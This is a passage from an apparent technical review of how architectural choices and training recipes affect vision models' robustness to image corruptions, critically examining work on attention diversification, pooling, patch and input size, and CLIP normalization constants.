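Guo and colleagues propose two remedies. One, token-aware average pooling, is a layer before attention that averages each patch with neighbours at several spacings. A small predictor sets the weight of each spacing for each patch. This lets more patches contribute to the tokens that attention selects. A fixed 5×5 average in the same place lowered the mCE of FAN-B-Hybrid, a FAN with convolutional early stages, from 46.1 to 45.5, but also lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points. The adaptive version lowered mCE to 44.9 and raised clean accuracy by 0.4 points.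 Almost all of the benefit came from the middle and deep blocks, where overfocusing is worst.

The second remedy, the attention diversification loss, is an extra penalty during training and leaves the finished network's layers unchanged. Let $A_i$ be the attention weights of output $i$ over $N$ patches. The loss first sets weights below $2/N$ to zero, which gives $\hat A_i$. It then measures how closely each output's weights match the average $\bar A$:

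$$\mathcal L=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat A_i\cdot\bar A}{\lVert\hat A_i\rVert\,\lVert\bar A\rVert}.$$

The loss is 1 when all outputs attend to the same patches and 1/√196, or about 0.07, when each of 196 patches attends only to itself. Training with this loss pushed attention towards the second pattern, which on its own would stop patches from exchanging information. When Guo and colleagues used both remedies, two heads in the last layer became mostly local, while the other six still attended more widely.

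The table gives mCE, with clean accuracy in per cent in brackets. The RVT network is RVT\*, judging by its size and scores.

| Added to the network | RVT-B\* | FAN-B-Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.8 (82.6) | 46.1 (83.9) |
| Token-aware pooling | 45.5 (83.0) | 44.9 (84.3) |
| Diversification loss | 45.2 (82.6) | 44.4 (84.0) |
| Both | 44.7 (83.1) | 43.7 (84.3) |

The pooling layer lowers mCE by 1.3 and 1.2, as expected from a 0.4-point rise in clean accuracy. The diversification loss lowers mCE by 1.6 and 1.7 with almost no change in clean accuracy, so it is more likely to have made the models more robust. But Guo and colleagues used ImageNet-C scores to choose the settings for this loss. With a cut-off of $3/N$ instead of $2/N$, the gain on FAN-B-Hybrid drops from 1.7 to 0.6.

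More than half of the combined improvement on FAN-B-Hybrid comes from four of the 15 corruption types, the three types of noise and pixelation. Corruption error falls by 4.8 to 6.3 points on the noise types and by 6.5 points on pixelation. It falls by only 0.3 points on defocus blur and rises slightly on elastic distortion.

### Does spreading attention really help?

Ponnock (2026) independently tested the diversification loss in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*. Ponnock trained small transformers on 100 ImageNet classes to copy a teacher's attention maps, and added the loss at four strengths. The outputs' attention patterns became less alike, as intended, and clean accuracy did not fall. At matched clean accuracy, the share of that accuracy retained on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-V2 changed by less than one point on average, with no trend as the loss grew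 stronger.

This is a reason to doubt that more varied attention generally makes a network more robust, but it doesn't refute the ImageNet-C result. None of those four tests uses synthetic corruptions, and a student that has to copy its teacher's attention can't spread it freely. With three training runs per strength, the uncertainty was at least ±2.6 points, more than enough to hide an effect of the size that Guo and colleagues report.

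*Your Attention Matters* (Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested a stricter remedy on small datasets. In doubly stochastic attention, the weights that each patch receives must also sum to one, which stops any patch from receiving most of the attention. Models trained on clean images and tested on foggy ones reached 67.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with this constraint and 67.0% with ordinary attention. With the constraint, accuracy was half a point higher on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and 4.5 points lower on CIFAR-100. The researchers had started with Gaussian noise but switched to fog because the kinds of attention hardly differed under noise. If overfocusing were a major cause of errors on noisy images, the constraint should have reduced those errors.

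van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, start from nearly the opposite complaint, that attention spreads too far into the background. Softmax weights are always positive, so their version computes a second set of weights that favours the lowest scores, subtracts a learned multiple of it from the first, replaces negative results with a tiny positive number and rescales the rest to sum to one. Suppose two object patches have scores of 1 and 0.8 and a background patch has −1. Softmax gives weights of 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07. With a multiple of 1, inhibited attention gives about 0.58, 0.42 and 0.

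Both complaints can be true, because one output's attention can be too diffuse while all the outputs' attention is too similar. Van der Wal and colleagues report a better relative mCE with inhibition than with ordinary attention in both a ViT-S and a DeiT-S, training each network three times. Clean accuracy hardly changed (78.9% to 79.0% for the ViT-S and 79.9% to 80.1% for the DeiT-S), so better classification explains little of any gain. But they scale the scores by the network without inhibition instead of by AlexNet, so the scores can't be compared with the mCEs of FAN or RVT.

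### Registers and fewer tokens

Registers are extra learned tokens where the network can store information about the whole image instead of reusing patch tokens. Fuller and colleagues replace them with a single "Jumbo" token, which is several times wider than a patch token and has its own feed-forward network. They report a 5.2% improvement on ImageNet-C with SAR, Niu and colleagues' test-time adaptation method. An adapted network learns from the corrupted test images, so this gain can't be compared with those of the unadapted networks above. The result also doesn't show whether registers themselves lower corruption error. *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (2025) uses register outputs as extra features for the classifier and reports gains on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch.

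Some transformers discard or merge tokens to save computation, and the timing affects robustness. *Later Is Better* (2026) compares removing tokens at an even rate with removing most of them in later blocks, which takes no more computation. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C̄, late removal raised ViT-S's accuracy by 2.0 points on blue noise and 1.1 on a checkerboard pattern, and DeiT-S's by 0.3 and 0.9 points. Both networks also improved on average on ImageNet-3DCC.

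### Comparing the gains with better training

The expected falls in this table assume 3 points of mCE per point of clean accuracy. The last two rows change only the training.

| Change | Starting network | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Fall in mCE | Expected fall | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVT design | DeiT-S | 79.9 → 81.7 | 54.6 → 50.1 | 4.5 | 5.4 | DeiT |
| Position-aware scaling and patch-wise augmentation | RVT-S | 81.7 → 81.9 | 50.1 → 49.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | DeiT, new augmentation |
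| FAN design | ViT-S | 79.9 → 82.5 | 56.2 → 47.7 | 8.5 | 7.8 | DeiT |
| Token-aware pooling | FAN-B-Hybrid | 83.9 → 84.3 | 46.1 → 44.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | FAN |
| Diversification loss | FAN-B-Hybrid | 83.9 → 84.0 | 46.1 → 44.4 | 1.7 | 0.3 | FAN, new loss |
| Pooling and loss | DeiT-B | 82.0 → 82.4 | 48.5 → 46.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 300 epochs, new loss |
| Pooling and loss | Swin-B | 83.4 → 84.0 | 54.4 → 51.9 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 300 epochs, new loss |
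| Distillation | ViT-S | 79.9 → 81.3 | 56.2 → 54.0 | 2.2 | 4.2 | DeiT, with a teacher |
| Patch labels | FAN-L-Hybrid | 84.3 → 84.8 | 43.0 → 42.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | FAN, two stages |

The patch labels come from *Fully Attentional Networks with Self-emerging Token Labeling* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which trains one FAN to label each patch and a second to learn from both those labels and the image's own label.

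The designs have a larger advantage over plain transformers with improved training than over a larger DeiT. Distillation brings ViT-S to 81.3% clean accuracy, the same as the FAN with channel self-attention, but the FAN's mCE is 2.6 lower. The gap is wider for a ViT-B pretrained to fill in hidden patches of images. Its mCE is 51.7 at 83.6% clean accuracy, while FAN-B-ViT reaches 44.4 at the same accuracy with fewer weights. Such training evidently improves results on clean images more than on corrupted ones. DeiT-B nearly matches the smaller FAN-S-ViT on both measures, but needs more than three times as much computation (17.6 against 5.3 billion operations per image).

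*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports a lower mCE for a plain ViT-B/16 than any network in the table has, but its scores are probably plain averages of corrupted error rather than mCEs. Training that regularizes which parts of the image the network relies on lowered the score from 40.86 to 38.75. The starting score is very close to the 41.1% mean corrupted error of the pretrained ViT-B in the MLP-Mixer comparison. If the scores are plain averages, 38.75 is equivalent to an mCE of about 49, slightly worse than DeiT-B's.

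There is little independent confirmation of these effects. Guo and colleagues report the same clean accuracy for FAN-B-Hybrid as the original paper, 83.9%, and an mCE of 46.1 compared with the original 45.2. This roughly confirms the full network's score but not the effect of its channel module. Medewar and Kavitkar (2023) examine the module in *Is Attentional Channel Processing Design Required?*, but they compare FAN with ordinary ViTs under adversarial attacks, not corruptions. The evidence for the convolution in the feed-forward network is somewhat stronger. Two groups found lower corruption error with it, although only Mao and colleagues tested it alone.

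## What do surveys of many pretrained models show?

Training networks on ImageNet takes a lot of computation, so each controlled experiment covers only a few designs. In a survey, researchers test networks that other groups have already trained and released on the same corrupted images, then relate the scores to features of the networks' designs. Kim and colleagues did this with 1,174 pretrained models from timm, a software library of image classifiers, using ImageNet validation images with added Gaussian noise. An effect that appears across so many networks is unlikely to come from one lucky training run. But a survey is limited to networks that already exist, and new designs usually arrive together with new training methods.

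### Separating a design element from its training

The simplest method is to compare matched pairs, such as two released transformers that share size, training data and recipe but differ in patch size. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) extends this to groups. It covers 326 public models and, for each design question, compares averages over only the models that exist in every version.

The other method is regression, which fits one formula to all the networks:

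$$E_i=\alpha+\theta x_i+\lambda r_i+\varepsilon_i .$$

Here $E_i$ is the corruption error of network $i$, $x_i$ is 1 if it has the design element, $r_i$ is 1 if its makers used a modern training recipe, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else. The effect of the element is $\theta$. If the survey has no record of recipes and leaves $r_i$ out, its estimate of $\theta$ tends towards

$$\theta+\lambda(\bar r_1-\bar r_0),$$

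where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the shares of networks with a modern recipe among those with and without the element. Suppose the element does nothing and the recipe lowers error by 7.6 points, as the DeiT recipe did for ResNet-50. If 90% of the networks with the element have the recipe and only 20% of the others do, the survey will credit the element with 5.3 points. That is about as much as Wang and colleagues gained from 16×16 patches. Adding more networks of the same kind only makes the wrong answer more precise.

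Training data can cause the same problem. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, scored 55 models on ImageNet-C. They report 100 minus the true mCE. The table lists their results converted back to mCE, with clean accuracy in brackets as a percentage.

| Network | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21K first |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 46.8 (83.8) | 40.4 (85.8) |
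| Swin-B | 54.4 (83.4) | 43.6 (85.1) |
| ViT-B | 65.7 (75.8) | 42.5 (84.6) |
| ConvNeXt-L | 44.6 (84.3) | 36.3 (86.6) |
| ViT-L | 64.6 (75.2) | 34.7 (85.8) |

When trained on ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-L has an mCE 20 points lower than ViT-L's, but ViT-L has the lower mCE when both are pretrained on the larger collection. Even the ImageNet-only results don't isolate the effect of design. DeiT-B, which Mao and colleagues list at 48.5, has essentially the same layers as ViT-B, so the 17-point difference between them comes almost entirely from training.

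Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that patch inputs, large kernels and fewer activation and normalization layers are essential to robustness, and that self-attention is not. They infer this from ConvNeXt's good scores and from Wang and colleagues' experiments, without changing any of these elements themselves. Their own table gives this conclusion little support. T2T-24, a transformer with self-attention, has a lower (better) mCE than ConvNeXt-S, 48.0 versus 49.5, although its clean accuracy is also lower, 82.4% versus 83.2%.

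### Why a gain of 506 places can mean very little

Kim and colleagues avoid some of these problems by using matched pairs. Their measure creates another one. They rank all 1,174 models by accuracy, once on clean images and once under noise of strength $\tau$, and take the difference:

$$\mathrm{RankDiff}_i(\tau)=\mathrm{rank}_\tau(i)-\mathrm{rank}_0(i).$$

A negative value means that the model has moved up. To justify the measure, they assume that accuracy falls roughly in a straight line, $A_i(\tau)=p_i-\rho_i\tau$, where $p_i$ is clean accuracy and $\rho_i$ is the rate of loss. A model that starts behind another but loses accuracy more slowly will overtake it at

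$$\tau^\star=\frac{p_i-p_j}{\rho_i-\rho_j}.$$

The rank difference is the number of models a network has overtaken minus the number that have overtaken it, so it depends on how many other models have similar scores.

A ViT-B with 32×32 patches, trained only on ImageNet, has the largest gain in the survey, reported in the ICML abstract as "up to 506 rank improvements". The version with 16×16 patches gains 375 places.

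| ViT-B, ImageNet only | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under noise (%) | Drop (points) | Clean rank | Rank under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 patches | 79.2 | 62.2 | 16.9 | 862 | 487 |
| 32×32 patches | 74.9 | 58.4 | 16.5 | 1,075 | 569 |

The two models lose almost the same amount of accuracy under noise, and the one with 16×16 patches stays 3.8 points ahead. The gap in rank shrinks much more than the gap in accuracy because noise spreads the surveyed models' accuracies over a wider range. On clean images, the two models are 213 places and 4.3 points apart, or about 50 places per point. Under noise, they are 82 places and 3.8 points apart, or about 22 places per point.

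A model that starts near the top also has little room to rise in rank. ViT-L with 16×16 patches and ImageNet-21K pretraining loses only 9.2 points, far less than either ViT-B above, but it starts in 141st place and rises 86 places. Kim and colleagues respond to such concerns by saying that they compare the rank differences of two related models and don't interpret the absolute values, but comparing the two ViT-B models in this way is still misleading.

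Comparing models with similar clean accuracy instead of similar size would be no more reliable. ViT-Ti with 16×16 patches and ViT-B with 32×32 patches have similar clean accuracy (75.5% and 74.9%), but under noise ViT-Ti has only 40.3% accuracy and ViT-B has 58.4%. Someone who compared only these two might attribute the 18-point difference to the larger patches, although ViT-Ti is also a much smaller network and was trained on different data.

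### Smaller input images

Plain accuracy gives stronger support to Kim and colleagues' finding on image size. They compare transformers that take 224×224 images with versions that take 384×384 images. Each table cell gives the smaller size first.

| Model and training data | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under noise (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti/16, ImageNet-21K first | 75.5 / 78.4 | 40.3 / 30.5 | 35.1 / 47.9 |
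| ViT-S/16, ImageNet only | 78.8 / 81.1 | 59.2 / 56.6 | 19.6 / 24.5 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 79.2 / 81.1 | 62.2 / 60.2 | 16.9 / 20.9 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet only | 74.9 / 78.8 | 58.4 / 59.7 | 16.5 / 19.1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21K first | 84.5 / 86.0 | 71.2 / 70.9 | 13.3 / 15.1 |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet-21K first | 85.8 / 87.1 | 76.6 / 76.2 | 9.2 / 10.9 |

Their tables contain 17 such pairs, two of which start from 256 pixels instead of 224. Noise lowers accuracy more at the larger size in 16 of them, and the extra loss averages 3.3 points over all 17. In 12 pairs, the larger size is also less accurate under noise, usually by less than two points. With 16×16 patches, a 384-pixel image yields 576 patches, compared with 196 for a 224-pixel image, so the larger size takes about three times as much computation, usually without improving accuracy on noisy images.

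Theorem 2 offers an explanation. Suppose an image contains independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ per pixel, and software shrinks it by a factor $s$ in each direction. Good resizing first smooths the image with a low-pass filter of width $g(s)$, roughly proportional to $s$, and then keeps every $s$-th pixel. After smoothing, the noise at every pixel has variance $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2$, where the $w_i$ are the filter's weights. Discarding pixels doesn't change the variance of those that remain. The noise gain per remaining pixel is therefore

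$$\gamma_\downarrow(s)=\sum_i w_i^2\le\frac{C'}{s^2},$$

where the last step applies Theorem 1, the corresponding result for stem kernels, to the smoothing filter. Going from 384 to 224 pixels means $s\approx1.71$, which leaves about 34% of the noise variance.

The low-pass assumption is more convincing for resizing than for patch stems, because resizing software averages neighbouring pixels, while a stem learns its own filters. However, the theorem applies only if the noise is in the image before resizing, and Kim and colleagues don't give the order in their description of the experiment. Shrinking an image also adds no information, so a network given the larger image could in principle do the same averaging itself. The theorem therefore shows only that small images make resistance to noise easier to achieve.

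The patch-size results also don't fit well with averaging as the only explanation. In Kim and colleagues' pairs, smaller patches go with higher accuracy under noise, while larger images usually go with lower accuracy. If only averaging mattered, both changes should lower accuracy, because both leave each patch with a smaller piece of the scene. Models are often fine-tuned further at the larger image size, which might explain part of the difference.

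They also trained ResNet-50 from scratch on their five small datasets with images of 224 to 896 pixels, and smaller images again gave better accuracy under noise. This makes the effect on Gaussian noise fairly credible. It may not carry over to ImageNet-C, whose stored images are only 224 pixels wide and must be enlarged for a 384-pixel network. In Yu and colleagues' ImageNet-C figures, 384-pixel images mostly hurt convolutional networks and helped those with attention.

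### Average pooling in the stem

Replacing the max pooling in ResNet-50's stem with average pooling raised accuracy under Gaussian noise on all five small datasets. Kim and colleagues repeated the test in two variants, ResNet-50-D and ResNet-101-D, which have three small convolutions at the start of the stem and average pooling wherever later layers shrink the grid. They also added a third kind of pooling, nearest-neighbour pooling, which keeps one fixed value from each window. The table shows percentage test accuracy under noise, averaged over the five datasets and five random starts, with clean accuracy in brackets where they report it.

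| Network | Max | Nearest-neighbour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 38.9 | 39.2 | 46.2 |
| ResNet-50-D | 44.0 (77.3) | 41.9 (76.7) | 49.3 (77.0) |
| ResNet-101-D | 47.4 (77.4) | 45.0 (76.2) | 51.6 (76.6) |

Average pooling beats max pooling in all 15 comparisons of network and dataset. Clean accuracy is slightly lower with average pooling in the two networks for which it is reported, so better classification of clean images can't explain the gain. Also using average pooling at every later downsampling step adds 1.4 points to ResNet-50-D and 0.1 to ResNet-101-D, so most of the benefit comes from the stem.

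Theorem 3 compares the errors that noise causes in each kind of pooling. For a window of $k$ values with independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the average has no bias and a mean squared error of $\sigma^2/k$. The maximum has a bias that is never negative. If all the clean values are equal, its mean squared error is

$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[M_k^2\big],$$

where $M_k$ is the largest of $k$ standard normal values. For a 3×3 window this is $2.56\sigma^2$, compared with $0.11\sigma^2$ for the average. If one clean value stands far above the rest, noise never changes which value is largest, and the maximum simply passes on that value with its own noise, an error of $\sigma^2$.

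The theorem leaves out what pooling does to the signal. Suppose one of nine positions contains an edge with value $a$ and the other eight contain 0. Averaging reduces the edge to $a/9$ and the noise from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/3$, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls from $a/\sigma$ to $a/(3\sigma)$. Max pooling roughly preserves the ratio when $a$ is large. Average pooling is therefore better for features that extend over several positions and worse for isolated ones, and only experiments can show which kind matters more in a trained stem.

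Nearest-neighbour pooling does worse than max pooling in 11 of the 15 comparisons. Under the theorem, it has no bias and an error of $\sigma^2$, so it should do better where the clean values are similar. Removing the bias of max pooling evidently isn't enough, and the gain from average pooling must come mainly from combining several values.

Kim and colleagues also draw on a comparison of four ResNet-50 variants, in which they treat pooling as the core difference. The comparison only partly supports this. The C and D variants have the same stem, but only D averages when it shrinks the grid later on. D has 41.3% accuracy under noise and C has 36.7%. The S variant shrinks the grid in the same way as C but has only 24.0%. S differs from C mainly in having twice as many channels in its stem, so something other than pooling causes the biggest gap. Results on some datasets also vary widely by chance.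 On noisy pet photographs, D reaches 36.1% in this comparison, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points, while apparently the same network reaches 47.8% in the pooling experiment.

### CLIP models and their input constants

CLIP trains an image network to match pictures with their captions. Kim and colleagues compare four ViT-B/16 models that start from CLIP weights with four that don't. Under noise, the CLIP models fall 74 to 158 places in the ranking, while the others rise 65 to 375. The difference is much less clear in accuracy itself, where the CLIP models lose 14.9 to 18.2 points and the others lose 10.6 to 20.9. Every CLIP model is still more accurate under noise than two of the four others.

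Kim and colleagues trace the weakness of CLIP models to input normalisation, which subtracts a mean $\mu$ from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$ before the first layer. CLIP models use standard deviations of about 0.26 to 0.28, while many ViTs use 0.5, a setting known as the Inception constants. To test the effect, they fine-tuned pretrained ViT-B/16 models on the pet dataset with three sets of constants. The table gives average test accuracy under noise in per cent.

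| Starting weights | Inception constants (0.5) | CLIP constants (about 0.27) | Usual ImageNet constants (about 0.23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six CLIP models | 79.5 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| Two supervised ViTs | 90.9 | 90.1 | 90.0 |

The effect on CLIP models is large. Switching to the Inception constants raised accuracy under noise by 6.5 to 21.6 points. Kim and colleagues explain this with a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. If the network after normalization has Lipschitz constant $L_z$, Theorem 4 states that a change $\eta$ in the pixels alters the output by at most

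$$\frac{L_z}{\sigma_{\min}}\lVert\eta\rVert_2,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of the three standard deviations. With the same $L_z$, the bound for the CLIP constants is 0.5/0.261 ≈ 1.91 times the bound for the Inception constants.

This explanation is weak, because an upper bound limits how sensitive a network can be but doesn't determine how sensitive it is. The ratio is also 1.91 for supervised ViTs, yet they gain less than a point on average. Dividing by a larger number shrinks the image's contrast as well as the noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same.

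Nor does $L_z$ have to stay fixed. A ViT's first layer is linear, so for one colour channel with weights $w$ it computes

$$w\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+b=w'\,\frac{x-\mu'}{\sigma'}+b',\qquad w'=\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\,w,$$

with a suitable new bias $b'$. Any network with one set of constants therefore has an exact twin with another set, which gives the same answer for every image, noisy or clean. Training can find either. The constants can matter only through the starting point and the course of training.

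The results on clean images suggest that this is what happened. On the aircraft dataset, switching from the CLIP constants to the Inception constants raised clean accuracy by 6.5 to 11.9 points in five of the six CLIP models, so fine-tuning evidently went better in general. The Inception constants produce smaller inputs, which make the updates to the first layer's weights smaller too, so fine-tuning may damage the pretrained filters less. Kim and colleagues could test this by rescaling the first layer before fine-tuning to cancel the effect of the switch, or by trying several learning rates with each set of constants.

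They did rule out one alternative explanation, the extra layer normalization that CLIP models have before the first block. A ViT trained with this layer did better under noise than one without it, with the right label among its top five guesses for 76.1% of images, compared with 69.0%. They also put blocks from a supervised ViT into a CLIP model, which didn't remove the weakness. That is poor evidence about the weights, though, because blocks from two separately trained networks weren't trained to work together.

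### Training every network the same way

To reduce differences in training recipe, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained 49 known designs themselves in *RobustART*. They trained every network for 100 epochs with light augmentation, using SGD for convolutional networks and AdamW for transformers and MLP-Mixers. Convolutional networks did best on ImageNet-C, followed by transformers and then Mixers, the opposite of what Bai and colleagues found.

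The training recipe explains much of the reversal. In tests by Tang and colleagues, mean corrupted error was 58.6% for ResNet-50 and 70.1% for ViT-B/16 trained with a light recipe. The transformer's clean accuracy was only 66.7%, which suggests that this recipe suited it badly. With a recipe designed for ViTs, its mean corrupted error fell to 58.5%, level with ResNet-50. These error figures treat the reported ImageNet-C score as plain accuracy. Tang and colleagues call it 1 − mCE, but it appears to be accuracy because ResNet-50 scores 41.4, while a true mCE of 76.7 would give 23.3.

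Tang and colleagues also used supernets, large networks that contain many smaller ones with shared weights. They varied input size, kernel size, depth and block width one at a time, using 600 subnetworks in total. They describe the effect of kernel size on corruptions and other natural changes as unclear, and the effect of input size as ambiguous. Because the subnetworks share weights, none can adapt fully to its own kernel size, so a real effect could be hard to see.

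NAS-Bench-201, a collection of networks made for research on automatic network design, is a cleaner but much smaller setting. Its networks differ only in a small repeated unit with six connections, each of which is a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, average pooling, a plain copy or nothing. This gives $5^6=15{,}625$ combinations, of which 6,466 are truly different. Every network was trained for 200 epochs with only flips and crops as augmentation. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) tested all of them on CIFAR-10-C.

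Accuracy on corrupted images rose almost linearly with clean accuracy, and it was higher in networks with more convolution weights. The best network reached 58.6% on average over all corruptions and severities. Search methods that used only clean accuracy found networks that reached 55.5% to 56.9%, only 1.7 to 3.0 points lower. The network with the best corruption accuracy differs from the one with the best clean accuracy by two changes: a 3×3 convolution is removed, and a 1×1 convolution elsewhere is replaced with a 3×3 one. Making any one change to the network with the best clean accuracy lowered both its clean and corruption accuracy.

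Among the 408 networks with exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions, most of the 20 best on corrupted images place the convolutions one after the other instead of side by side. Two in sequence cover a 5×5 region, so the advantage could come from covering a larger region, as with larger kernels, or from depth. Jung and colleagues also report that accuracy under adversarial attacks, rather than on corrupted images, ranges from 20% to 41% among networks with equal numbers of weights.

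The rankings of these networks on different corruption types were mostly uncorrelated. This matters for every average across corruption types, because a design that does well on one type may do poorly on another, even when all the networks share a training recipe.

### Where the surveys agree

The most consistent finding is that networks with higher clean accuracy usually do better on corrupted images. Jung and colleagues find this in tiny networks, Liu and colleagues find it in large ones, and *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) finds it in ViTs and ResNets. Hendrycks and Dietterich, in the first survey of this kind, concluded that years of new designs had brought only "minuscule changes in relative corruption robustness".

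The surveys also agree that transformers gain more than ResNets from extra training data. In Tang and colleagues' runs, pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowered mean corrupted error by about 20 points for ViT-B/16 and 1.3 points for ResNet-50. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, ViTs are less robust than ResNets of similar size when the training set is small, but more robust to most corruptions after pretraining on JFT-300M, which has about 300 million images. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* also finds that larger models and more data help, but too little to justify the resources they require.

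The surveys agree much less on individual design elements. Kim and colleagues recommend large patches, while *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* reports gains from smaller patches after pretraining on large collections. Both can be right because the two papers measure success differently. None of these surveys isolates the effect of the number of activation or normalization layers.

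CLIP models allow a somewhat fairer comparison of designs, because OpenAI trained several of them on the same data. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores them relative to the largest transformer, ViT-L/14, instead of AlexNet. In a driving scenario, the ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 versions have mCEs of 1.25 and 1.27, about a quarter worse than the transformer. But the transformer is also a much bigger network, so this comparison changes both size and design. Tu and colleagues tested 84 CLIP models on ten types of corruption and, according to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), found that the design of the image network strongly affects how much blur hurts performance.

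## Do the gains hold for other model sizes, training data and corruptions?

The evidence for patch stems, larger kernels and fewer layers comes mostly from networks that need about 4.5 billion operations per image, trained on ImageNet alone and tested on ImageNet-C. Many classifiers in use are larger, were trained on far more images, and receive images with kinds of corruption that ImageNet-C doesn't contain.

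### Robust-ResNets at the size of DeiT-B

Wang and colleagues also built a larger version of each finished Robust-ResNet. They widened the four stages to 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 channels and added more than 20 blocks to the third stage. The last column of the table shows how far each error lies below the line through Bai and colleagues' three ResNets.

| Network | Operations (billions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean corrupted error (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
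|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-200 | 15.1 | 81.7 | 42.2 | −0.3 |
| DeiT-B | 17.6 | 81.8 | 37.9 | 3.8 |
| Robust-ResNet, depthwise bottleneck | 17.2 | 80.5 | 38.8 | 6.0 |
| Robust-ResNet, inverted bottleneck | 17.1 | 81.6 | 35.5 | 6.6 |
| Robust-ResNet, depthwise convolution first | 17.1 | 81.9 | 35.1 | 6.3 |
| Robust-ResNet, depthwise convolution last | 17.3 | 81.3 | 35.6 | 7.3 |

Three of the four networks have 2.3 to 2.8 points less corruption error than DeiT-B, a larger lead than their small versions had over DeiT-S. The depthwise bottleneck has 0.9 points more, but its clean accuracy is also 1.3 points lower than DeiT-B's, which on the ResNet line would mean about 3 points more corruption error. It therefore seems to be a weaker classifier in general, rather than one that lost its resistance to corruption as it grew. Enlarging it raised its clean accuracy by only 1.1 points, compared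 with 1.4 to 2.7 for the other three.

The comparison with DeiT-B is less closely matched than the one at the small size, because Wang and colleagues trained these networks with the recipe for ConvNeXt-B. They also tried the DeiT recipe and saw no significant improvement, but report no scores for it. ConvNeXt-B is therefore a useful second reference. Finder and colleagues measured its mean corrupted error at 36.6% and its clean accuracy at 83.8%. The most similar Robust-ResNet, with the depthwise convolution first, has 1.5 points lower corruption error and 1.9 points lower clean accuracy. The two networks differ mainly in their stems (16×16 against 4×4 patches), kernel sizes and type of normalization.

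Wang and colleagues did not train the unchanged blocks at this size or leave out one change at a time. The combination evidently still works in larger networks, but how much each part contributes is unknown. For example, adding large kernels to patches brought no further gain in the small networks, but this could differ in a network with 20 more blocks.

Replacing convolution with attention lowered mCE at all four model sizes that Yu and colleagues tested, but the Robust Vision Transformer's advantage over DeiT almost disappeared in the largest network.

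### Comparing designs within OpenAI's CLIP models

*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* compares OpenAI's CLIP models, all trained on the same 400 million captioned images, on six tasks. The language model GPT-4o picked corruptions from a fixed list to suit each task. The mCE in this table is relative to ViT-L/14, so a score of 1 matches that model. The figures in brackets are percentage accuracy on each task's undamaged images.

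| Task | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14, 336 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving scenes | 1.25 (66) | 0.84 (82) | 1.01 (74) | 0.85 (74) |
| Food | 1.52 (73) | 1.51 (71) | 1.25 (81) | 0.90 (87) |
| Industrial parts | 1.05 (65) | 1.10 (61) | 0.98 (65) | 0.91 (70) |
| Medical images | 1.64 (66) | 1.32 (81) | 1.38 (78) | 0.91 (86) |
| Facial expressions | 1.28 (68) | 1.11 (70) | 1.22 (66) | 0.97 (68) |
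| Satellite images | 1.65 (70) | 1.40 (75) | 1.23 (80) | 0.92 (87) |

ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 differ in patch size, and each has the lower mCE in three of the six tasks. In every task, the model with the lower mCE also does better on undamaged images, so there is no sign that large patches give extra protection. If anything, small patches look better on relative mCE, which is higher for ViT-B/32 in five tasks. But that score is unstable here because it divides by the accuracy that ViT-L/14 loses to corruption, which can be close to zero. For example, ResNet-50's relative score reaches 10 in the facial-expression task.

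ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 are a fairer comparison of the two families than ResNet-50 and the much larger ViT-L/14, because they need similar amounts of computation. DeiT-B needs 17.6 billion operations for 196 patches, so the same blocks should need about 4.4 billion for ViT-B/32's 49 patches, close to the 4.1 billion of an ordinary ResNet-50. ViT-B/32 has the lower mCE in five of the six tasks. In four of those it also classifies undamaged images better, and in the fifth the difference in mCE is only 0.01. With training data held fixed, these results therefore give no clear evidence that transformers resist corruption better than can be explained by their being better classifiers on most of the tasks.

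ViT-L/14 has a lower mCE with 336-pixel images than with 224-pixel images in all six tasks, although one summary in the paper mistakenly reverses this result. Kim and colleagues found that larger images made most pretrained transformers less robust to Gaussian noise. These findings can both be right, because GPT-4o's list of corruptions also includes rotation, brightness changes and rain, which averaging over pixels does little to counter.

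The paper also recommends QuickGELU, an approximation of GELU that takes less compute, because ViT-L/14 did better with it in five tasks. The improvement probably doesn't show that QuickGELU is a better design choice. OpenAI released only one ViT-L/14 for 224-pixel images and trained it with QuickGELU, so the "baseline" version is probably the same set of weights run with an activation function they were not trained for. Elsewhere, the paper lists a plain ViT-L/14 whose clean accuracies almost match those of the QuickGELU version, which fits this explanation.

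### Corruptions that depend on distance

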